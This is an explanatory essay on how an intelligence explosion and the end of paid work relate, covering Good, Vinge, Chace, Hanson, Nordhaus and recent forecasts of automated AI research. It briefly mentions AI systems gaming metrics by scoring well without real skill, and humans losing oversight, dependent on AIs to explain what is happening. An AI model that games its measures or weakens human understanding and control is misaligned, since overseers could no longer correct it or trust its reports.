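# The technological singularity and the economic singularity: how an intelligence explosion and the end of paid work relate

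## What the two singularities are

Writers on artificial intelligence use the word "singularity" for two events. The technological singularity, the older idea, is the point at which machines exceed human intelligence by so much, and improve so fast, that nobody can foresee what follows. The economic singularity is the point at which machines do so much of the work that most people can no longer earn a living by working. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point where the usual rules stop working, as division does at zero.

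Much of the debate about the two singularities concerns how they are linked. People who doubt that there will be a runaway in machine intelligence can stop worrying about mass job loss only if it depends on that runaway, and it may require much less. People in this debate often use the same words to mean different things, and some of their disagreement disappears once the meanings are clear.

### The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity

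The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Nobody had built one by then, but today's leading AI systems do use large artificial neural networks, roughly as he expected. The term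 now means a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress at the earlier pace fit into months.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and called the event the singularity, the name that stuck. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds greater than ours to bring another jump of that size. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he listed three other routes to it: computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the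 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, not the superhuman minds that were central to Vinge's own idea.

The mathematical sense of "singularity" still appears in formal models of AI progress. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals and stays finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, then two, then one, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into sixteen years, and the formula gives infinity at year sixteen. Some models of self-improving AI behave this way, though the people who use them seldom expect reality to. An intelligence explosion in the everyday sense requires only the steep part of the curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026)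 suggests that a hyperbolic curve might fit real progress closely until progress nears some upper limit, and then fit less and less well.

### Three meanings of "economic singularity"

Vinge already expected machines to take jobs, and he listed "true technological unemployment" among the symptoms people would notice as the Singularity approached. In *Two Singularities*, the British writer Calum Chace (2015) treated this as a separate event, the economic singularity, which he expected "well before the technological singularity", within about three decades. He called it a singularity because he thought nobody could describe the world that would follow. He thought it could be very good for a society that had prepared. A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would keep people fed, but he believed they would also need an entirely new form of economy, and he could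 not say what should replace the present one.

Chace has since worded the idea in several ways. In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), which introduces his book of the same name, he wrote that most humans would become unemployable. In the publisher's summary of a later book by Chace, *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities*, machine skill makes "many of us" unemployable. The strictest wording is in *the economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, which appeared on his website in mid-2026: for every task a person might do for money, some machine can do it cheaper, better and faster. People would still cook, care for relatives and pursue hobbies, but no one would pay them to work without a subsidy.

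On that strict wording, the two singularities nearly coincide. The tasks people do for money include proving theorems, running companies and designing AI. Machines that beat everyone at all of these tasks would together outperform the best human experts at nearly everything that needs thought, which is the usual definition of superintelligence. On the looser wording, the two could be much further apart, because machines could put most drivers, clerks and shop staff out of work while remaining poor at original research. The expected gap has shrunk, perhaps partly because of the wording. Chace (2025) put it at only "a few years", with 2040 as a reasonable date for the end of jobs. Two plainer terms help distinguish the ideas. *Full automation* is the state in which machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. The *economic transition* is the change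 from an economy in which most adults can live by their work to one in which they cannot. Full automation would very probably bring about the economic transition, but the transition could come earlier.

Economists often use "economic singularity" to describe a change in output rather than in jobs. On 1 September 2015, two days before Chace published his post, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) used the phrase in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* for a boundary in computing and AI after which economic growth "will accelerate sharply". He discussed jobs because the computer scientists he was writing about expected people to become economically superfluous, but his definition would hold even if everyone kept a job. His tests at the time suggested that the boundary was not near. Some later economists define the term more strictly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses it to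 mean that output becomes unbounded in finite time, as in the sixteen-year example. In its model, this happens because growing stocks of data and machinery reinforce each other, although either one alone would give only finite growth.

The growth meaning has had less attention than the jobs meaning. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, cited an earlier survey which found that economists studying AI had mostly worked on labour markets and written little about a sudden change in growth.

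A third meaning also dates from 2015, when the American writer Steven Hill used "economic singularity" in *Raw Deal*, a book about gig work. According to *In Defense of Freelancing*, a hostile review in Reason, Hill means an economy that implodes from too few jobs and too little consumer demand because a technological elite has captured the wealth. The Chinese labour economist Cai Fang (2026) took up the term, crediting Hill, in *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (roughly, "Preventing an AI 'Economic Singularity'"), published in *Beijing Daily* on 2 November 2026. Cai uses it to mean a harmful turning point at which AI replaces jobs and widens inequality, and so holds back growth. Workers who lose their jobs or earn less also buy less, so firms cannot sell all the extra goods that better technology lets them make. Cai compares this to "Engels' pause", the stretch of the early Industrial Revolution when technology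 advanced and workers' living standards lagged behind.

Cai's definitions differ from both earlier ones. He treats the technological singularity, or at least the arrival of AI that matches people in all areas, as inevitable, and the economic singularity as a possibility that may follow from it. He expects the danger to jobs to come after such AI arrives, if schools keep training people in the skills at which machines are strongest. Chace puts the events in the opposite order. Cai also uses "economic singularity" to mean a slowdown in growth, whereas Nordhaus used it to mean an acceleration. Cai thinks good policy can prevent the economic singularity, and he urges governments to break the link between the two singularities.

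### Four separate things

These rival uses involve four developments that people often confuse. An intelligence explosion refers to how fast AI improves. Superintelligence refers to a level of ability, however long it takes to reach, at which AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task that needs thought. Explosive growth refers to the economy's total output, with a usual threshold of about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent world rate. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Labour displacement means that people lose paid work, hours or pay because machines do their tasks more cheaply. Chace often uses the example of horses, which were displaced even though they had not become any worse at pulling. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses today.

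Each of these can happen without some of the others.

| What happens | What does not happen | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | An intelligence explosion | AI gets slightly better every year and overtakes the last human experts after four decades. No single year looks dramatic. |
| Very fast growth | Mass job loss | Robots multiply what factories make. People move into nursing, teaching and building, where customers still need or want a person. |
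| Mass job loss | Unusual growth | Software replaces most call-centre and office staff at 5 percent below the cost of their wages. Firms save a little, and the country produces hardly more than before. |
| An intelligence explosion | Explosive growth | AI designs medicines and power stations in days, but patients still spend years in trials and builders still need years to pour the concrete. |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, but serious people hold views close to some of them. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) defend the last row in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but still think it much more reasonable to expect growth of 4 to 5 percent a year over the next ten to fifteen years than growth above 10 percent. They contrast this with the 10 to 15 percent that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company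 Anthropic, has spoken of, and the 30 percent or more that the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of.

The top row has weaker support. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports on MIT research by Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who examined thousands of real work tasks and found that AI's ability to do them rises steadily, without sudden leaps. This is evidence that progress is smooth but not that it is slow, since steady progress can also be fast.

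*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a mixed case, a sudden AI shift in which total output rises while ordinary households consume less. The gains go to owners of shares that those households cannot buy. National growth would be high in such a year even though most families would be poorer.

### Labour share, elasticity of substitution and bottleneck tasks

Three ideas from economics come up again and again in arguments about these combinations.

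The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land. Suppose a bakery has £100,000 left each year after paying for flour and electricity. If the bakers earn £60,000 and the owner keeps £40,000, the labour share is 60 percent. If the owner then buys a machine that does half the baking, lets half the bakers go and sells the same number of loaves, wages fall to £30,000 and the labour share to 30 percent. A lower share does not always mean that workers are worse off. If the bakery's income had also grown tenfold, a 30 percent share would be £300,000, more than the original £60,000.

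The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, based on how much the mix of the two changes when their relative price changes. Suppose a restaurant can wash dishes by machine or by hand, and machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to staff. If the restaurant responds by using 20 percent more machine time for each hour of staff time, the elasticity is about two, and machines take a larger share of the washing-up budget. If it uses only 5 percent more, the elasticity is about one half, and machines take a smaller share of the budget even though the restaurant uses more of them. If the elasticity is exactly one, the shares stay the same. Two inputs are good replacements for each other when the elasticity is above one, and depend on each other when it is below one. For example, a firm with one driver gains little from a second lorry unless that lorry can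 drive itself.

For Nordhaus, the growth question depends on this number. If information technology can readily replace other inputs in production, or other goods that people buy, then its rapid improvement can raise growth across the whole economy. If it cannot, the improvement eventually stops mattering, because people still need things like food that information technology cannot replace. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) asks about a different elasticity, that of *demand* for computing, meaning whether people buy so much more of it when the price falls that their total spending rises. This affects whether data centres will pay for themselves, which is a separate question from whether machines can replace staff.

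A *bottleneck task* is one that machines cannot yet do and that limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose a house sale takes ten days of work, nine on paperwork and one on a surveyor's visit to check the roof and look for damp. If software does the paperwork instantly, the sale takes one day instead of ten. Software a thousand times better wouldn't shorten it further, because the surveyor's visit would still take a day. Until a machine can do the inspection, the surveyor may earn more, because many more sales are waiting for a visit and sellers will pay more to get one.

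### Four views of how they relate

*The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil's 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts opinion on jobs alone into three views. There are four main positions on how jobs and the intelligence explosion relate. Chace and others expect job losses to come first, caused by machines well short of superintelligence. A second group expects the intelligence explosion to come first and economic upheaval to follow from it, perhaps within a few years. A third expects AI to transform the economy by spreading through ordinary work of every kind, without a sudden explosion inside the AI laboratories. A fourth expects both AI's abilities and its effects on work to change gradually, at a pace set largely by how long firms and households take to adopt new technology.

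## The view that job losses come first and need no superintelligence

A machine can take someone's job once it is good enough and cheap enough at the tasks the employer pays for, even if it is useless at everything else. Software that reads invoices can replace an accounts clerk without being able to hold a conversation or design better software. People who expect job losses to come first argue that most people earn their living from a handful of tasks that many others could do about as well, so machines far short of superintelligence could take their jobs.

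### The case for jobs going first

In July 2016 Chace pointed out that most people in rich countries work in services, where they earn their living largely by recognising what they see, understanding speech and using language. Machines already classified faces better than people did and were catching up at speech.

This argument does not require machines to improve themselves. Human engineers can make all the improvements, as they did with looms and tractors, and firms have good reason to pay them for it. Labour is the largest cost in most products and services, as Chace wrote in 2025, so a company that spends £10 million a year on a call centre will pay well for software that answers the phone and does not need it to do original physics.

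Most economists reply that in the past, machines made goods cheaper, people bought more of them, and new jobs appeared. They call the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the English workers who smashed weaving machines in the early nineteenth century. Chace, in *Economists can be surprisingly dangerous*, accepts this history but thinks it is a poor guide to the future. Earlier machines replaced physical labor, so the people they displaced could move to mental work. Machines are now taking over mental work too, and he sees no reason to expect that people, rather than machines, will do the new jobs.

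Chace also doubts that economies invent many new kinds of work. By his figures, 90 percent of Americans working in 2016 did jobs that already existed in 1900. But this supports his argument less than he thinks. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 4 percent in 1970. If his figure is right, the people who left farming mostly moved into existing occupations, so an economy can absorb many displaced workers without inventing new kinds of work.

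Some economists expect creativity and empathy to keep people in work. Chace replied that most jobs call for little creativity, and that machines can fake empathy well enough for many purposes. For example, many patients adore Paro, a robot baby seal that care homes use.

The futurist David Wood, in *Disbelieve?* (2024), sets the bar for an economic singularity lower still, requiring only that most people cannot earn a *sufficient* income from paid work, even if they have jobs. He gives the example of people who wash cars by hand because they cost less than a machine. He adds that Uber drivers earn less than the taxi drivers who once spent years learning the streets. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in an endorsement of Chace's 2018 book that its principal argument "seems to be correct".

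### Chace's dates and the split he feared

In 2016 Chace assigned one danger to each of the next three decades, though he called the timings "just wild guesses". In the 2020s people would panic as they saw what was coming. In the 2030s governments would bungle the introduction of a basic income, and poverty and riots would follow. The danger for the 2040s was "the Gods and the Useless", a phrase he borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

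In a separate sketch of the year 2025, Chace imagined which jobs would go first. In it, self-driving vehicles put almost all of America's five million professional drivers out of work, and the government replaces 80 percent of their income for two years to keep them calm. Law firms are also laying off many thousands of the country's 1.3 million lawyers, whose salaries the government cannot afford to replace. Chace called the sketch an "un-forecast" and said it would certainly not come true exactly as written.

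In 2015 Chace predicted that even Americans would quickly accept a basic income once it was undeniable that most of them were unemployable. He worried more about a society in which a small minority owned most of the wealth and were the only people taking part in the economy. In the 2040s scenario the basic income works well. Hardly anyone has a job, and most people live better than a middle-class American did in the 2010s. But new technologies, including ones that improve mental ability, now arrive so fast that each is obsolete before it becomes cheap enough to spread, so only the owners get them. The owners grow stronger and cleverer than everyone else and hide in protected enclaves, and some of them conclude that they will eventually have to dominate the rest of humanity or eliminate it. In the happy version, the owners transfer their AI to communal ownership, recorded on a blockchain and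 separate from the state.

Mass unemployment would leave people dependent on the owners, but it would not by itself turn the owners into another species. That frightening part of the story would happen only if technology advanced faster than it could spread. This would take much more than machines that can do most jobs, and it looks rather like the early stages of the technological singularity.

By 2025 Chace had changed his mind about how jobs would disappear. He now calls it a mistake to expect professions to be automated one after another while unemployment slowly rises. As long as some jobs remain that only people can do, he argues, spending will shift towards them and nearly everyone will find work, although they will have to change jobs more and more often. When machines can do those last jobs too, an "avalanche" will take the economy from full employment to full unemployment. He illustrates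 this with a story in *the economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, in which a worker's job description changes once in 2030, twice in 2031 and four times in 2032. In 2033 several companies release AI agents with the common sense of an adult within days of each other, and within months most companies in the rich world have replaced most of their staff. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) disagrees in *What will be left for us to work on?* He takes self-improving AI seriously, but he thinks nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

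### Hanson's objection and the bet

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Chace's book in 2016 and found its main evidence weak. Chace thought this wave of automation was different from earlier ones, largely because of what machines had recently shown they could do. Hanson objected that people had said the same in every earlier automation boom, each time pointing to impressive demonstrations. Chace had anticipated this objection in the book. He wrote that deep learning, the source of the recent demonstrations, had only just become effective thanks to faster computers and larger data sets, and that its major applications were still to come.

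Chace based his case on three premises: machines can in principle do the tasks that make up our jobs, they are approaching or passing human ability with images and language, and they are improving exponentially. Hanson replied that all three could have been true for centuries, and could stay true for centuries more. He argued that exponential progress in technology is compatible with a fairly constant rate of job loss.

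Suppose the hardest job needs a billion times as much computing power as the easiest, a difference of about thirty doublings. If jobs are spread evenly across those doublings, each one lets machines take over about a thirtieth of all the jobs. The number of jobs lost per doubling stays the same even as computing power explodes. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that past technological changes of similar size happened without massive job loss.

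Hanson's reasoning depends on that even spread. Jobs may instead be bunched, with a great many of them requiring the same few abilities that AI still lacks. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue this in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They say that AI has automated only a tiny share of the economy, so extending that trend would put full automation centuries away. They prefer to list the core abilities that AI would need for a very broad economic effect, and to count how many it has gained in the past ten or fifteen years.

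Chace and Hanson bet on one missing ability, common sense. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2016) described it as knowing, for example, that stoves are hot and that people don't usually own twelve toasters. He noted that many believe computers with plenty of it could make better employees than people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2015 that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered $5,000 against $100 that they would not, which made sense for him only if he put the chance that they would below about 2 percent. Chace accepted in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, but declined to argue about the rest of the review, so he didn't answer Hanson's point about demonstrations more fully there. He said the deadline was 23 July 2026 and the judge was David Wood.

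Who should have won the bet depends on what counted as common sense. Chace's example was knowing what would happen if someone threw a chair from a stage into an audience. People would raise their hands to protect themselves and get upset, and some might be hurt. Today's chatbots can predict all of that. But Hanson had offered odds against "full human level common sense AI", and in the mid-2026 discussion paper Chace himself attributed AI's failure to take over whole jobs mainly to a lack of common sense. The chair test was therefore a poor guide to whether a machine could hold down a job.

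They also disagreed about the effect on the economy. Chace thought that if most people lost their incomes, demand would collapse and the economy would shrink. Hanson answered that markets need high *average* demand, not high demand from the typical household. For example, nine households might earn £30,000 a year each and a tenth £130,000. If the nine fall to £15,000 and the tenth rises to £400,000, the typical household loses half its income but total income rises by a third. The economy keeps growing if the rich household spends or invests the money, but may not if it does neither. Mass job loss could therefore happen without an economic collapse that would force governments to act.

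### If machines can do every job, they can do AI research

Chace's order of events faces another difficulty, which comes from the definition of full automation and needs no forecast about technology.

1. Employers pay people to do AI research, so AI research is a job.
2. If machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, they can do AI research better and more cheaply than people.
3. So full automation cannot come before machines can do AI research.

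The argument concerns what machines can do, and a government could still require laboratories to employ people. It also does not show that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even if machines took over AI research, progress might be slow or limited to some fields. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. Whether automated research would speed itself up is a separate question.

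This argument is a bigger problem for Chace's recent account than for his early one. In the early account, drivers lose their jobs first and lawyers next, so a long period of mass unemployment could begin with machines that can't do AI research. In the recent "avalanche" account, nearly everyone has work until machines can do the last human jobs, and by then the machines can also do AI research. In Chace's scenario, agents that can do any human task arrive in 2033, and by 2034 they "continuously improve themselves". The same machines therefore bring about the economic singularity and start improving themselves at almost the same time. The remaining gap between the two singularities is the time those machines need to go from doing all paid work to far exceeding people at everything else. Chace expects this to take a few years, because "there is more to life than jobs", but it could take months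 if self-improvement is fast.

### When machines do 90 percent of a job

The early version still holds because most people could lose their livelihoods while machines still failed at some jobs, including AI research. Imagine an insurance industry with 1,000 claims handlers. Each claim takes a handler an hour. Reading the forms, checking the policy and writing the letters takes 54 minutes, and the other six need judgement, for instance when a customer's story seems inconsistent. Software now does the 54 minutes of work at almost no cost, so each handler can settle ten times as many claims.

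A machine can displace most of the workers in an occupation without being able to do the whole of anyone's job. Suppose software lets 100 insurance claims handlers do the work of 1,000. The number of claims stays about the same when handling them becomes cheaper, so 900 handlers lose their jobs, even though the software cannot judge a doubtful claim, let alone design a better AI system.

The result would differ for a service that people buy more of when it gets cheaper. Suppose the 1,000 workers give legal advice, wages are the only cost, and the labour needed for each piece of advice falls by 90 percent, as does the price. If customers buy ten times as much advice, they spend the same total as before, and all 1,000 workers keep their jobs at the old pay. If customers buy only five times as much, 500 workers lose their jobs.

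Whether the claims handlers' losses add up to an economic transition depends on what work, if any, the 900 find next. In an article from the Kellogg School of Management (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones gives the example of the combine harvester. One machine lets farmers harvest millions of pounds of corn in a day with far less labour. The change was painful for some, but other parts of the economy grew and workers moved into them. Partial displacement would end most people's ability to live by their work only if something stopped displaced workers from moving into other jobs.

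A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that software could leave displaced workers with fewer alternatives than farm machines did. A farm machine does one sequence of tasks in one setting, so a displaced labourer can learn another. Software that can replace a paralegal can probably also do the other jobs a paralegal might move to. Firms can also copy software without limit, so they don't need to wait for a factory to build more.

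This is the best reason to think that mass job loss could come before machines can do AI research, but it also implies a shorter gap between the two, because software gets closer to general intelligence as it learns to do more kinds of work. Chace's early order requires a machine that can do most of the jobs displaced clerks could take up, but not the work of the people who build it. Such a machine is possible, but how long it would stay that limited depends on how early machines learn to do AI research compared with other jobs.

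### The order of events in 2026

Events so far suggest that it may be one of the first. Chace's sketch of 2025 began with drivers, but in 2026 AI has settled famous mathematical problems while the world's largest economies, as he notes in the discussion paper, remain close to full employment. One result in July concerned a problem that had once wrecked the doctoral thesis of the mathematician Yitang Zhang. Timothy Gowers, also a mathematician, said it was the first result from a language model outside his own area that he had "very definitely heard of", according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 20, 2026* (2026). Quiggin, writing in late November, said AI might radically transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. He thought this was a bit more plausible than superintelligent agents taking over the economy.

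This undermines the assumption that ordinary jobs will go first because they are easier, though it is consistent with the claim that a machine can take a job without being superintelligent. A system that can prove theorems may still be poor at running an office. Paid work demands less brilliance than research mathematics but often more reliability and local knowledge. A mathematical problem can fit on a page, a computer can check the proof, and a hundred failed attempts do little harm. An office manager has to know which customer is about to leave and which supplier always delivers late, and one bad mistake can outweigh a month of good work.

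Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments that produce a score, so in this respect it is closer to mathematics than to managing an office. Machines might therefore take over a large part of it while most clerks and drivers still have their jobs. Slow adoption also makes this more likely. Chace blames "human inertia" for holding automation back, and an AI company has less inertia to overcome than most employers because its staff build the tools and can use them as soon as the tools work.

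## The view that economic upheaval follows from an intelligence explosion

Some forecasters expect AI to first improve itself inside a few AI companies, then become far more capable than people, and only after that upend the economy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, holds this view. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the small research non-profit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse have worked out the later stages in detail, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came round to much of the view in November 2026. The full sequence has four steps:

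1. AI takes over AI research inside a few companies.
2. AI software improves very quickly.
3. The resulting AI speeds up the rest of science and engineering (the "technology explosion").
4. Robots and factories build more robots and factories (the "industrial explosion").

### Automating AI research

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and they have begun training it to do the rest of the research. If they succeed, he expects the remaining humans to be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and to depend on the AIs to explain what is happening.

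*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, calls the threshold a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A system could pass this test and still be very bad at other jobs, such as selling insurance.

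Patel (2026) expects such a system soon because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he recounts that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He attributes this to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, which work best on well-defined problems with checkable answers.

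He thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so a proof of some isolated conjecture may be worth little to them. An AI company wants to know whether a new way of building a model makes it better or cheaper, and it can find out by trying. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers had already found its main component, a technique called attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have done so.

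The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This answer applies to AI research only if the field mostly needs better combinations of existing ideas. Patel argues that it does, because deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years without much new theory.

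Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a model trained to score highly may learn to do so without gaining the skill. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods invented for one task often work on others, as the transformer did after researchers built it for translation. His reply is convincing for the early part of training, when the only aim is to predict text. It is less convincing for running a long project or handling a difficult client, because there is no agreed way to score those skills.

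*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a possible period of several years in which AI is vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse at most white-collar jobs. This is compatible with Patel's argument, which requires only that AI research resemble mathematics. Very few people would lose their jobs at this stage, because the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers.

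### From better research to better AI at everything

One reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3, a model from 2020. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models, and to end with systems as generally capable as people.

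This step assumes that AI can improve a great deal without many more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, or robots build more chip factories, and discusses the time lag in each. The software loop can start sooner than the others because a better program can run on chips that a company already owns. It would still die out if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

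An intelligence explosion might also stall for lack of data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the public training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially. Patel thinks this supports his view, because AI researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else. The study is less informative about jobs that depend on know-how nobody has written down. If AI has to learn those jobs in ordinary workplaces, companies will need to put it there first, and job losses could start before the explosion is over.

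### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told the Senate that he saw about a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

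METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and his fellow forecasters inferred a speed-up from AI so large that even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4 percent chance. On 10 November they announced that all of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, and better than top experts at virtually every task, would arrive before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

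Patel published his essay three days later. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

These changes are large for so little new evidence. METR's estimate covers a single company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The forecasters used several methods that gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but many of these methods relied on the same estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction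 but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent.

All these dates are for when AI will have certain abilities. Mowshowitz notes that the time until a system has an ability differs from the time until it affects the physical world.

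### The technology explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. The decade would begin soon after AI's total research ability matches humanity's, though the results might take a few years to show. Their argument starts from the difference in growth rates between the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4 percent a year, and AI research effort, which they expect to multiply several times over every year.

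They use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Doubling the effort therefore raises the pace of progress by only about 68 percent. They set β at 2.4 because the easy discoveries come first. Each doubling of the technology level cuts the progress from a given amount of effort by about 80 percent.

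If research effort grows 4 percent a year, the formula gives steady technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. For technology to advance ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to increase roughly 600-fold. In the paper's conservative projection, in which AI does not speed up its own software research, effort rises fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. According to the formula, that would bring more than three hundred years of progress.

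One objection is that science requires more than thought. Drug trials would still take years, and laboratories would still need equipment and people to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Progress in mathematics and computer science could also make up for slow progress in medicine. They allow for another tenfold increase in effort to overcome the physical obstacles, and the total increase they require is still far below the projected ten million-fold increase.

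Their calculation is weakest in how it combines thinking with physical work. It gives the two an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity is below one, there is a limit to how much extra thinking can make up for. For example, a five-year trial may still take five years even with ten million times as much thinking. In a footnote they test a more pessimistic formula, in which the same increase in effort makes technology advance only about thirteen times as fast as now. They concede that the case is then no longer clear, especially once discoveries also become harder to make.

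The reply about averages also gives less support to a forecast about jobs than to one about technology as a whole. A century of progress in mathematics would not put plumbers out of work. Their jobs depend more on progress in robotics, where MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulation can help. In the meantime, scientists and engineers would lose much of their work to AI, but laboratories might hire more people to carry out experiments, perhaps with AI as their manager.

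### The industrial explosion

Until now, extra machines have eventually been of little use without extra people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this limit would disappear once AI could do the thinking and robots could do the manual work. Robots could then mine the materials, make the parts and build the factories for more robots.

They give a rough calculation to show why companies would pay for this. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and can work nearly around the clock, roughly five times the hours of a full-time employee. If it replaces people paid $50,000 a year, it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After about $25,000 a year for power, upkeep and wear, it pays for itself in under six months. The calculation assumes a robot as good as the person it replaces, which they don't think exists yet. It also implies a grim future for wages, because people would have to compete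 with robots that cost about $5,000 a year to run for each worker replaced.

The change would start slowly because people would have to build the first robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill describe a first phase in which AI directs human labour, followed by one in which machines reproduce themselves. Electricians could do well in the first phase. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which the number of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years, and they think growth could later become much faster.

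AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates faster growth, with physical output in a fully automated economy doubling about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the thinking people do.) The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to work out how much steel, machinery and electricity the economy must use to make more of itself, and how quickly it could grow if labour were no longer scarce. Measured national income might grow more slowly than physical output, because goods that become very cheap also count for less in it.

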